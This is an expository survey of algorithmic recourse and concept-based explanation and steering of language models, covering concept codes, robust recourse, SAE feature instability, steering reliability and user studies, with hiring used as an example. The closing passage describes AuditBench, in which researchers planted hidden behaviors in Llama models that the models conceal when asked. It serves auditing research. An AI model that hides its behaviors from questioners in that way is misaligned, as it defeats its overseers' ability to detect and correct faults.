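Steerling needed practice with injected concepts because they put it in an unfamiliar state. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) measured how unfamiliar such a state can be. They built models that write restaurant reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, writer's gender, cuisine and tense. An encoder turns each training review into a concept code, a list of 32 numbers for each attribute. Small classifiers read the attributes from the code, and the code adjusts the layers of a language model as it writes.

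To request a new review, someone has to supply a code without having a review to encode. The obvious method is to search for a code *z* that makes the classifiers show the desired values:

minimise Σₐ error(*Wₐzₐ*, *cₐ*)

Here *a* runs over the four attributes, *Wₐ* is the classifier for one of them, *zₐ* is its part of the code and *cₐ* is the requested value. The search got the classifiers to predict the requested values, but the reviews had the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time across four models, and guessing would give about 42.5%. Many texts repeated the same words or drifted to other subjects, and a language model used as a judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review.

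Bing and Shao traced the failure to the codes found by search. They measured how far each code lay from the codes of 4,000 real reviews, scaled by how much those codes normally vary. Real reviews scored about 1, while the codes found by search scored 3.3 to 3.7. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, a code found by search disturbed the layers about 40 times as much as a real review's code did.

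They then trained a small network to predict the average code for each combination of attributes. The table compares the methods on combinations the models had seen in training.

| How the code was made | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Search using the classifiers alone | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| The same search, with a penalty for unusual codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
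| Predicted average code | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The penalty alone recovered much of the loss, which supports the diagnosis. On the one combination that the models had not seen, the predicted codes scored between 55% and 76% across the four models. A second test is more reliable because it held out half of the combinations, and there the predicted codes beat the search by 7.4 to 18.8 percentage points. The strongest existing method for controlling a review still did better at a matched model size, scoring 68.7% on the single held-out combination compared with 61.5% for the predicted codes.

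Sun and colleagues also used an extreme value, setting a concept to 100, yet their steering mostly worked. This is probably because their concept layer sits just before the final weighted sum, where a large value only adds a large amount to the scores of certain words. Bing and Shao's code passes through many layers, each of which can magnify the disturbance.

The same problem arose in recourse research when Wachter and colleagues' search proposed a grade average of −1.6. In both cases the search found values that satisfied the model's formula but that no real case would have. Impossible advice is easy to notice because the student can't follow it, but a developer can load an impossible code into a model without any warning, and the concept readings will still show that the edit succeeded.

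The remedies are similar too, since both restrict the search to cases that could occur. To test the applicant's CV without the gap, the hospital's developer could use the values that the encoder gives to real CVs from similar people who worked throughout, instead of changing one number. But an average code discards whatever is particular to one text. Bing and Shao found that these details are mostly noise in restaurant reviews, but in a job application they may be the applicant's best argument for an interview.

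## Whether the explanation and the remedy survive change

The payroll applicant may need six months to earn her bookkeeping certificate, and the hospital may change its rule in the meantime. Under the scoring rule used earlier, the certificate would raise her score from 6 to 11, above the pass mark of 10. If the hospital raises the pass mark to 12 while she is studying, she will also need one more year in post to reach 12 and get an interview.

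Even if the rule stays the same, she could carry out the advice imperfectly. If the rule counts only full years and she leaves her job after eleven months, she will score 11 and the hospital will reject her. Recourse searches make near misses like this likely because they look for the smallest change that works, which usually just barely meets the threshold. *Perfect counterfactuals in imperfect worlds*, which *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) cites, models this problem as noise in how people carry out advice.

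The advice also depends on which model the hospital happened to choose. Suppose a second rule would have predicted job performance equally well:

score = 6 + 2 × years in post + 3 if certified − 4 if there is an employment gap

Both rules give the applicant 6 points today, but with a pass mark of 10 they lead to different advice.

| What she does | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the certificate | 11 | 9 |
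| Works two more years | 8 | 10 |
| Gets the certificate and works one more year | 12 | 11 |

Under the first rule she should take the course, but under the second rule the course alone would not be enough. The last option takes more effort than the course alone but works under both rules, and under the first rule it still works with the higher pass mark.

### Advice that allows for a new model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this idea into a search. Their method, ROAR, looks for advice that works even after the worst plausible change to the model:

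*x″* = arg min over *x″* ∈ *A* of max over *δ* ∈ *Δ* of [ *ℓ*(*M*_δ(*x″*), 1) + *λc*(*x*, *x″*) ]

Here *x* is the person's present case, *A* is the set of changed cases she may aim for, and *M*_δ is the model after a shift *δ* in its weights. *Δ* is the set of shifts the search allows for. The penalty *ℓ* is high when the shifted model refuses her, *c* is the cost of the change, and *λ* sets how much cost matters. The search alternates between finding the shift under which the current advice does worst and adjusting the advice to withstand that shift. If the hospital could only raise the pass mark, and by at most two points, the worst case would be a pass mark of 12, and the search would recommend the certificate and another year.

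Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on scoring models, so their results don't directly show how advice about a language model would fare. They computed advice with one model, then checked it against a second model trained on different data. The table gives the share of advice that still worked on the second model for logistic regression, a simple type of model. Nearly all the advice had worked on the first model.

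| What changed in the data | Nearest counterfactual (Wachter) | Cheapest action (Ustun) | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors in German credit records | 54% | 53% | 94% |
| Small-business loans from a different period | 31% | 16% | 98% |
| Students at a different school | 29% | 43% | 67% |

When effort was measured another way, only 9% of the easiest actions still worked after the change in the loan data. Results also varied considerably between repetitions, especially on the credit records. Switching to data from a different school is a harsher test than routine retraining, but correcting errors in a dataset is ordinary maintenance, and it still invalidated almost half of the conventional advice.

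ROAR's advice usually required more of people, and on the credit records its average cost was about three times that of the other two methods. Someone who follows the advice may do more than necessary if the model never changes, and someone who finds it too demanding may not try. ROAR also protects only against the shifts in *Δ*, which Upadhyay and colleagues assume are small. Later methods make other assumptions. For example, *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) compares its algorithm with ROAR and with another method designed for shifts in the data.

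The hospital could also protect the applicant by promising to judge her under the old rule if she reapplies within a year. Upadhyay and colleagues say that a decision-maker must be able to honor its advice when someone follows it in full. A promise requires no extra effort from her, whereas robust advice makes her do more to guard against changes that the hospital controls. But the hospital would have to keep the old rule running, which is easy with a one-line formula and may be impossible with a language model that it rents from another company.

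### Small changes to the text

An explanation can also change when the model stays the same. If the applicant replaces "bookkeeping" with "accounts" in her CV, a description of what the model detected should stay much the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAE features meet this standard. They measured how many of the most active features two texts have in common, and how much a deliberately chosen change of a single token could alter the result. These are the main rates for Gemma 2 9B:

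| Aim of the change | Result |
|---|---|
| Disturb the active features as a group | Overlap with the original features fell to roughly 20–30% |
| Make the features resemble those of an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubled |
| Switch single features on or off, with no other text as a target | Switching off worked for about 90%; switching on failed |
| Switch single features to match an unrelated text | Switching on worked for over 60%, switching off for about 90% |

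The failures in the third row probably involved features that never become active for any text. Other models and datasets showed similar patterns.

The model still seemed to represent the general subject or tone of the altered texts, since probes trained to detect it missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. So the feature-based description changed much more than the information the probes detected. Li and colleagues didn't check whether a decision based on the text would have changed, so some of the altered features may have reflected real changes in what the model would do.

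In a milder test, closer to an honest applicant editing her CV, another language model replaced one word with a synonym, and about 30% of the active features changed. But none of the individual features the researchers tracked, including the strongest ones, switched on or off. Most of the changes were therefore probably among weaker features, and a short explanation that names only the strongest may be more stable than the 30% suggests. The texts were also at most about 30 tokens long, so one word mattered more than it would in a CV. An auditor could reword a CV several times and report only the features that stay active in every version.

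### Training the explainer again

Training an SAE starts from random values, and different starting values can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets those values. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine between its direction and that of its match in the other SAE was at least 0.7. By this measure, 30% of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any other run.

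Some unmatched features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Yet the closest feature in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. If the hospital and the applicant each hired an expert to explain her rejection, the experts could produce different lists of sensible concepts from the same model and CV.

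Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training far more often, producing 96 SAEs for one layer of the small model GPT-2. They estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as

*p̂ᵢ* = *Xᵢ* / 95

where *Xᵢ* is the number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for feature *i*. The average was about 0.75. Some 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the SAEs were smaller, which tends to increase agreement, and a match had to meet a looser standard.

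Removing the features that reappeared damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. The unstable features responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided it differently. Two SAEs might similarly both capture information about career breaks, one with a single feature and the other with separate features for "unemployment" and "long intervals between dates".

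More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The type of SAE mattered more. Most of these SAEs kept only the 64 strongest features for each token. SAEs trained with the simpler penalty described earlier had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Pooling features from several runs and building a new SAE from the most reliable ones can avoid this trade-off. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test, this preserved almost all of the accuracy.

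A feature can have a good label and still not reappear when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some features still received labels that scored well, but few of those features reappeared in other runs. An auditor who wants to cite a feature in a complaint should therefore show that it recurs across several random seeds, because neither a good label nor a well-functioning SAE establishes this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the point about well-functioning SAEs in its subtitle. Even a recurring feature may have no effect on the decision, because a feature that detects a concept doesn't necessarily control it.

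### Steering across prompts and behaviors

Steering can work on average and still backfire on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, checked individual questions in 40 datasets, each about one behavior. The model chose between two answers, one of which showed the behavior. For several behaviors, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The effect of steering varied partly with whether the desired answer was labeled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the steering vectors.

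Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect on each question as

effect = (*L*⁺ − *L*⁻) with steering − (*L*⁺ − *L*⁻) without it

where *L*⁺ and *L*⁻ are the model's raw scores for the desired and undesired answers. The effect was negative for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 behaviors. A negative effect doesn't necessarily change the answer, but on a borderline CV it could. If steering against employment gaps worked on average, the hospital might still reject some people because of the steering.

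Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the examples used to build a vector pointed in similar directions. Changing the prompts used to collect those examples often changed the vector's direction but didn't consistently improve it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, suggests that a single direction often poorly approximates how a model represents a behavior. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strength failed on about a quarter of prompts, and much stronger steering changed the answers but often made them incoherent or irrelevant.

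A deployer would normally choose one steering strength and keep it. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering this way in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, with pass-or-fail tests of control, preservation of other abilities, and robustness to changes in the prompt. They applied two steering methods to four models in a task about refusing requests. None of the eight combinations passed the control test, four preserved the model's other abilities, and one passed the robustness test. The robustness test uses the worst result, and the hardest change put the prompt into an encoding that small models may be unable to read. On average, the eight combinations kept 87% to 98% of their original score when the prompt changed, so the pass rate makes steering look more fragile than it would be under ordinary rewording.

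A change of language is a more realistic test for an employer. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built steering methods with English examples and tried them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B. The first two columns of numbers give the increase in how strongly answers expressed the concept, and the next two the loss in how well answers addressed the request, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall improvement that carried over to the other languages.

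| Method | Concept, English | Concept, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Vector trained on pairs | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The concept appeared almost as strongly in the other languages, but the quality of the answers fell more. A developer who checked only whether steering still produced the concept would miss this damage. The study compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. No form of steering expressed concepts more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without causing more side effects. The models were small and dated from 2024.

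### Replacing the whole model

A new language model may differ from the old one in every weight, so the small shifts in ROAR's formula describe the change poorly. A steering vector built for the old model has no defined meaning in the new one, so the developer has to build another. Success with the old model is also weak evidence that the same method will work on the new one. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families in *Steering off Course*, whereas the original studies had used only a few models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

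Findings about which concepts can be steered may carry over better between models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applies a model's final output step to its middle layers and counts how often the correct word already ranks first. This count predicted how well steering worked across 24 simple concepts. Counts from a small Qwen model also predicted steering in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical ranking). Steering worked for continents but hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even. A developer could use this test to screen concepts after an update, but it covers only one-word answers.

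None of these experiments tests whether advice based on one language model still works on its successor. The retraining results come from scoring models, and the SAE studies keep the language model fixed. This gap matters to the payroll applicant because companies often replace deployed models, possibly more than once while she takes her course. Her advice might last longer than the scoring results suggest, since two capable models could both rate a payroll applicant higher for having a bookkeeping certificate. Or it might fail sooner, because a new model can respond differently to the same sentence even if the hospital's criteria stay the same.

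### Advice that changes only the verdict

Sometimes the hospital changes its rule because people have followed its advice. Suppose 100 people apply. Of the 20 who have the certificate, 16 would do the job well, and of the 80 who don't, 32 would. The certificate is a useful signal because the success rate is 80% among people who have it and 40% among those who don't. The hospital then publishes its rule, and 40 typical applicants who lacked the certificate get one.

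If the course teaches them enough to reach the same 80% rate, the certificate remains a good signal and the hospital has better applicants. If they buy certificates from a website that teaches nothing, only 16 of the 40 would do the job well, and the success rate among certificate holders falls to 32 of 60, or 53%. The hospital now has a reason to give the certificate less weight, and an applicant halfway through a proper course loses the benefit of the advice she was given.

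Buying the certificate is gaming, which here means changing the verdict without changing what it was meant to measure. The six tests don't rule this out, because a purchased certificate is valid, actionable and cheap, and it may be robust until the hospital notices. Rewording a CV is less clear-cut. Describing her payroll work more plainly may help the model judge an applicant correctly, but copying phrases from the job advertisement may only raise her score.

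A deployer that expects gaming may give vague reasons, mention only the facts that are hard to fake, or say nothing. This is easiest to justify where the people affected include attackers, as with the access-control rules in Arunkumar's study, and where the deployer can't verify what they submit. But an altered explanation is worse than an openly withheld one, because an honest applicant can't know that she should ignore it.

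In hiring and lending, the arguments for disclosure seem stronger. An applicant who learns that her age or a misread date counted against her can't use that information to game the system. The hospital can deal with bought certificates by checking who issued them, which it should do even if it keeps the rule secret. Secrecy tends to favor people who can pay a coach or know someone on the staff, so it may reduce gaming mainly among those with the least help. And if wording alone can reverse a rejection, hiding the explanation doesn't fix that defect, which still harms applicants who didn't happen to choose the right words.

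Deployers can also manipulate explanations. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use small input changes to make a biased or harmful output look harmless in its SAE features. Comparing decisions on matched CVs avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the features.

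## Studies of people using concept displays and controls

Most of the experiments described so far used programs to edit prompts, activations and concepts. A program can replace every wrong concept value with the right one, but a recruiter has to notice that a value is wrong, know the right value and think the correction is worth the effort. Studies with people can test whether they do this, though many mainly record how people felt. Several studies found felt control without measured control, or the reverse. Felt control is a person's own report that they could make the system do what they wanted, and measured control is a change in the result that someone else can check, such as a higher share of correct answers.

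### A dashboard for a chatbot's picture of its user

Earlier researchers had proposed showing users how a chatbot represents them, but Chen and colleagues appear to have been the first to build such a display, add controls and give it to users. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, uses reading probes to detect how the model represents the user and separate control probes to steer it. To train the reading probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the model's activations at the end of that sentence. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, when the model is about to answer.

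They tested both sets on 30 questions for each attribute. For each question, they steered the model once towards each of two opposite values, such as female and male, and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the values. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
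| Steering success, reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The probes that were better at detecting concepts were worse at steering the model, as in the later experiments on detection and control. The success rates show that steering changed the answers in a recognisable direction, but not that it improved them. When Chen and colleagues set the user's status to low and asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot said there were no direct flights, although it had suggested some before the change.

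Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, including early ones when the model had little information about the user, the dashboard's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The size of that gap is uncertain because the study included only eight men and eleven women.

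Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a chatbot's estimate about a user was wrong but explained its responses. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. A display like this can accurately show a model's mistaken inference about a person, which the person needs to know about to dispute it. The man could also fix the problem without misrepresenting himself, by setting his gender to male.

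A woman in the study got better answers by doing the same thing. She said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Her control over the chatbot was effective, but it was poor recourse, because she had to have the system treat her as someone else, and women who never thought of trying this would keep getting worse answers. The change passes the validity test but fails on feasibility, because the case it describes couldn't really occur for her. It is more useful as grounds for a complaint to the developer, who could correct the problem for everyone. Three participants reported more detailed answers with the gender set to male, though these were their impressions from a few answers.

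Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One saw a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrink to eight days when he set his status to low. Participants rated their wish to use the controls at 6.0 out of 7, and five said without being asked that they preferred a button to writing a long prompt. But the study compared whole interfaces, not the button with a typed sentence such as "I'm a man", so it doesn't show that steering passes the advantage test.

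### Sliders that suggest what to change

TalkTuner's designers chose its four attributes in advance, whereas *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) derives its controls from differences among the model's own drafts. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts for the same request, and the system averages the activations for each draft. It then finds up to three directions along which the drafts differ most. Another language model names each direction by comparing drafts from its two ends. For an urgent message about a production crash, the names were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness". Each direction becomes a slider that the user can move to steer the model.

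Sixteen people revised the same five drafts twice, once with the sliders and once by prompting the same model. Half started with the sliders and half with prompting. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
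| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding and finished faster with them. They may have been faster partly because they had fewer things to try, since Mallavarapu and Gu told them to rely on the sliders in that condition instead of typing instructions.

All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 indicated that they would not have thought of these changes when writing a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't find a word for it, and recognised what they wanted in a slider called "Dissonance". This is a benefit of concept-level explanations, because people can't request a change they haven't thought of. The figure of 15 probably overstates the benefit, because participants wrote down their aims before they saw the sliders, and some had already expressed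 the same idea in other words. For example, someone who wanted a message "more straight to the point" then chose "Directness".

A language model might also suggest useful changes without access to activations. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people two sets of slider names for each of four requests, one from their method and one from GPT-5.6 Luna. The participants preferred the method's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They judged about the same share of names useful (81% for the method and 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna), but found more of the method's names both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). They saw only the names, and nobody has tested whether prompting with a list of suggestions would work as well as the sliders.

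The sliders reduced effort but did not clearly make participants feel more in control. Nine participants felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompting, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. One who preferred prompting wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want." The study provides weaker evidence about measured control, because participants judged their own success and no independent readers rated the finished texts. Participants also gave a middling 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that the sliders changed only what their labels described.

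### Matching a chatbot to a person's preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured both a chatbot's output and people's impressions of it. Fourteen people rated their preferences from 1 to 10, such as how far they leaned towards budget or luxury. They then asked the chatbot, which ran on Gemma 2 9B, for help with gifts, a holiday, restaurants and recipes, using a different interface for each task. One interface offered only prompting, and the other three also steered the model along the relevant preference.

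To measure which preference an answer expressed, the researchers compared its meaning with the meanings of two sets of Yelp reviews, for example reviews of cheap places and of expensive ones:

effect = cos(*e*, *ē*₊) − cos(*e*, *ē*₋)

Here *e* is the chatbot's answer written as a list of numbers, *ē*₊ is the average for reviews at the luxury end, and *ē*₋ is the average for reviews at the budget end. A positive effect means the answer is more like the luxury reviews than the budget ones. The table shows how closely this measure correlated with people's stated preferences and with the strength of the steering, where 1 is a perfect match.

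| Interface | What sets the steering strength | Correlation with stated preference | Correlation with steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | No steering | 0.11 | – |
| Slider | The user, at any time | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Calibration | The user's choices between pairs of sample answers | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Learning | The user's complaints during the chat | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The slider gives the clearest evidence of measured control, because its position predicted the answers and the answers matched the person's preferences. Calibration produced the closest match to people's preferences, but the steering strength it chose was almost unrelated to the answers. Participants may have achieved some of that match by typing requests to the chatbot. One participant, whose calibration strongly favoured budget gifts, repeatedly asked for more luxurious ones until the chatbot complied.

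Despite this difference, people's ratings of control, satisfaction and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ significantly between prompting and any of the steered interfaces. They did expect the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. Everyone's favorite was one of the three steered interfaces, with six choosing the slider, five learning and three calibration. But three of the four interfaces used steering, so a steered one was more likely to be chosen even by chance. In interviews, some people said being in control was very important, while others wanted the system to work out their preferences.

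The evidence for this advantage is also weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people would not be statistically significant, so the strong significance that Bo and colleagues report must come from counting many answers from each person. They describe their prompting interface as a relatively weak baseline because it gave people no help in expressing their preferences. A current chatbot that asked "What's your budget?" might match people's preferences just as well.

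### More trust without more control

A display can also make people feel better about a system without changing how they use it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before chatting, one group saw a chart that predicted the chatbot's traits, such as empathy, toxicity and a tendency to flatter, from the model's activations. The other group saw only definitions of the traits. People could revise their instructions at any time.

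Participants' predictions differed from the activation-based scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so the chart gave them information they lacked. Yet participants who saw the chart revised their instructions no more often than those who didn't, and they trusted the chatbot more. The extra trust had a weak basis. Karny and colleagues had checked the scores against sample instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight pairs of opposite traits, but only 34% for making things up, a trait that matters a great deal in a chatbot that advises people in distress.

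People who customise a chatbot may trust it too much as a result. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) reports that some participants considered their customised AI more reliable because they had set its preferences and boundaries. It also warns that better behaviour doesn't make a system more accurate, and that providers still limit what users can change.

Even real control may help people less than expected. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared an AI agent that let people review and edit every response before it was sent with one whose freedom to act depended on the risk. People were better at spotting leaks of private information with the second agent, although it gave them less control. A recruiter who can edit every concept on every CV may similarly overlook the one that matters, and might do better if the system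 flagged doubtful values.

### People correcting a model's concepts

Control is easier to measure in tasks with known right answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of such tasks. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of birds into two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of support and gave no feedback on their answers.

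| Support from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could edit | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did better than people without support, and slightly better than the model's own accuracy of 80%. Seeing the concepts also helped people resist some of the model's errors. On emails that the model got wrong, 68% of answers were correct when people could see the concepts but not edit them, compared with 55% when they saw only the model's answer. Overall, though, people did not do significantly better with either version of the concept display than with the model's answer alone, and being able to edit the concepts added almost nothing.

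One reason is that about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did, even though the researchers offered a £5 bonus to the five most accurate participants in each group. Those who did edit mostly made sensible edits. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%.

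People were right 88% of the time on the sparrow task when they edited at least one concept and 79% when they edited none. Editing made no difference on the email task. Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing helps when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to check and people actually use the controls. The sparrow results fit this, but people who choose to edit may also be more careful in general. The researchers reply that more careful people should then have done better on the emails too. This is reasonable, though care may help more when the evidence is visible in a photograph. The random assignment gives clearer evidence for showing people concepts than for letting people edit them.

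Experts had similar difficulty turning edits into better decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked 12 people with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each with help from a concept bottleneck model. Seven of them edited the model's concepts, making 93 edits in total, and 14 of those edits changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. When players edited concepts, they agreed with the model on 87% of moves, compared with 77% otherwise, but their play did not improve significantly.

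People made many of these edits to see how the model would respond, so the low share that changed its output doesn't mean that the rest failed. Still, people's corrections usually made the concept values more accurate but not the model's final answers, except with a deliberately weakened blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighed concepts differently from people. A dermatologist may correct the feature that seems most important and find that the model's diagnosis barely depends on it. The blackjack study also had only 13 people per group, and Bogani and colleagues point out that it used continuous sliders for facts that can only be true or false.

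Editing worked better in an earlier text-document recommender that Furby and colleagues describe. When users changed the values of concepts, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. These users were the authority on what they wanted to read, whereas a dermatologist can be wrong about a skin lesion and a recruiter can misread a CV.

### Predicting a model is easier than changing its answer

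Testing whether people can change an output takes time, so researchers often test whether an explanation helps a reader predict it. This property is called simulatability. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, built a test of this kind for concept-level explanations of text classifiers. A reader first learns which concepts matter for each class, for example that "surgery" points to "surgeon" in a set of short biographies. In some versions, the reader also sees examples with the classifier's answers. The reader then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without any explanation of those texts. The score is

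accuracy = share of new texts *x* for which *Ψ*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the classifier and *Ψ* is the reader. The target is the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Poché and colleagues wanted to compare many methods in thousands of settings, so they used language models instead of people as readers. The best method for finding concepts, non-negative matrix factorisation, beat having no explanation in 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and SAEs did so in 57%. Two other standard methods did worse than no explanation. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o mini answered the question without using the concepts. Explanations helped once the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0".

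The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the methods the same way. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gives some reason for caution. In that study, 15 people and a language model used the same written descriptions of a model's objectives to score its responses. Over 400 judgements, the people's scores correlated only moderately with the language model's (0.497).

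Even with human readers, predicting a model's decisions would be a weaker test than successfully changing them. Suppose the hospital's model rejects everyone without a bookkeeping certificate and ignores employment gaps. Of 100 applicants, 50 have a gap and 45 of them lack the certificate, while only 5 of the 50 without a gap lack it. A recruiter who believes the model rejects people for gaps will predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly, but removing every gap from the CVs won't change any decision. The predictions are mostly right because applicants with gaps usually lack the certificate too, and removing a gap doesn't give them one.

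A reader can also predict a model's decisions perfectly and still have no recourse, as with a rule that excludes everyone over fifty. People can sometimes get the output they want without being able to predict it, as when a writer moves a slider back and forth until the draft looks right. Prediction matters more to the payroll applicant, who can't take several courses to see which one works. A better test for her case would be to have readers predict the decision on a changed CV and then run the model on it.

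### Who took part and what was at stake

The participants in the studies of chatbot controls already knew such systems well. Sixteen of TalkTuner's 19 participants were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. Thirteen of the 16 people in the DimSteer study used AI for writing every day. The 12 people who tested *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for finding and steering SAE features, were all computer science students with experience of language model research. Results from such groups could understate or overstate how useful the controls would be to beginners. People who write prompts every day may gain less from a slider than a beginner would, but they may also be quicker to notice when its label is wrong.

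DimSteer's two interfaces received equal ratings for success, but one may still have worked somewhat better, because a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest difference. The larger studies by Bogani and colleagues are more reliable on this point, but they used image and email classifiers with six concepts each, which are much simpler than a chatbot.

Participants also had little at stake if they got a bad gift idea or misidentified a sparrow. They had no strong reason to enter false values, whereas a job applicant might. A recruiter with 300 CVs to read would have less time for each than a volunteer has for ten photographs, so the share of people who never use the controls could be higher than a third.

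All of these participants were users of a system or advisers to it. None had been refused a job or a loan, followed an explanation's advice and applied again. An experiment could approximate this by giving volunteers a rejected application and an explanation, letting them make only changes a real applicant could make, and running the model on the revised application.

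## What audits of language models show

An auditor wants to change how a model treats everyone, not just the result of one application, and usually only the developer or deployer can make that change. Recourse for an auditor therefore means finding a problem, proving it well enough to challenge the developer, and getting it corrected. In the hospital case, the auditor would have to suspect that the screening model penalises career breaks for childcare, show this with evidence the developer can check, and see the model's decisions change.

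### Searching for planted behaviors

Audits of real models are hard to score because nobody has a complete list of the models' faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviors, which it would not disclose when asked directly. For example, some versions subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally.

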